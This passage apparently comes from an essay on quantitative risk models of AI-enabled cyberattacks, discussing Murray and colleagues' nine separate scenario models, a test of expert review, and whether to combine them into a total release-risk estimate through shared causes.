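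Separate models are also easier to review. Murray and colleagues tested this by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, although this was a single test with one reviewer. But a reviewer who checked only the ransomware model, even line by line, would have no reason to ask whether the password sellers' model had already counted some of the same damage.

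A joined model would help a company decide whether to release an AI system. The company needs to know how much total risk the system adds, and all the scenarios will involve that same system. Murray and colleagues agree that a total would be desirable, but found that each scenario had to be narrow before anyone could estimate it credibly. Adding up the nine results would leave out most other attacks and count some damage twice. Even if the sum gave the right expected loss, it would give the wrong probability of an extreme loss.

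Sceptics can reply that a joined model would only replace known gaps with guesses, since nobody has good data on how often safeguards fail in several scenarios at once. A single total might also look far more reliable than it is. These are good reasons to present the result cautiously, but weaker reasons to leave out the connections, because leaving one out is also a guess.

A middle option would take less work. The nine models already give separate results for each level of AI capability, so an analyst could keep them as they are and add a small network for the causes they share. With three yes/no causes, such as hidden capabilities, working safeguards and widespread adoption of better defences, each model would need eight runs, or 72 in total, which would take very little computer time. Experts would still have to say how each cause changes each factor, and modellers would have to sort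 out the overlapping attackers and the stolen passwords by hand.
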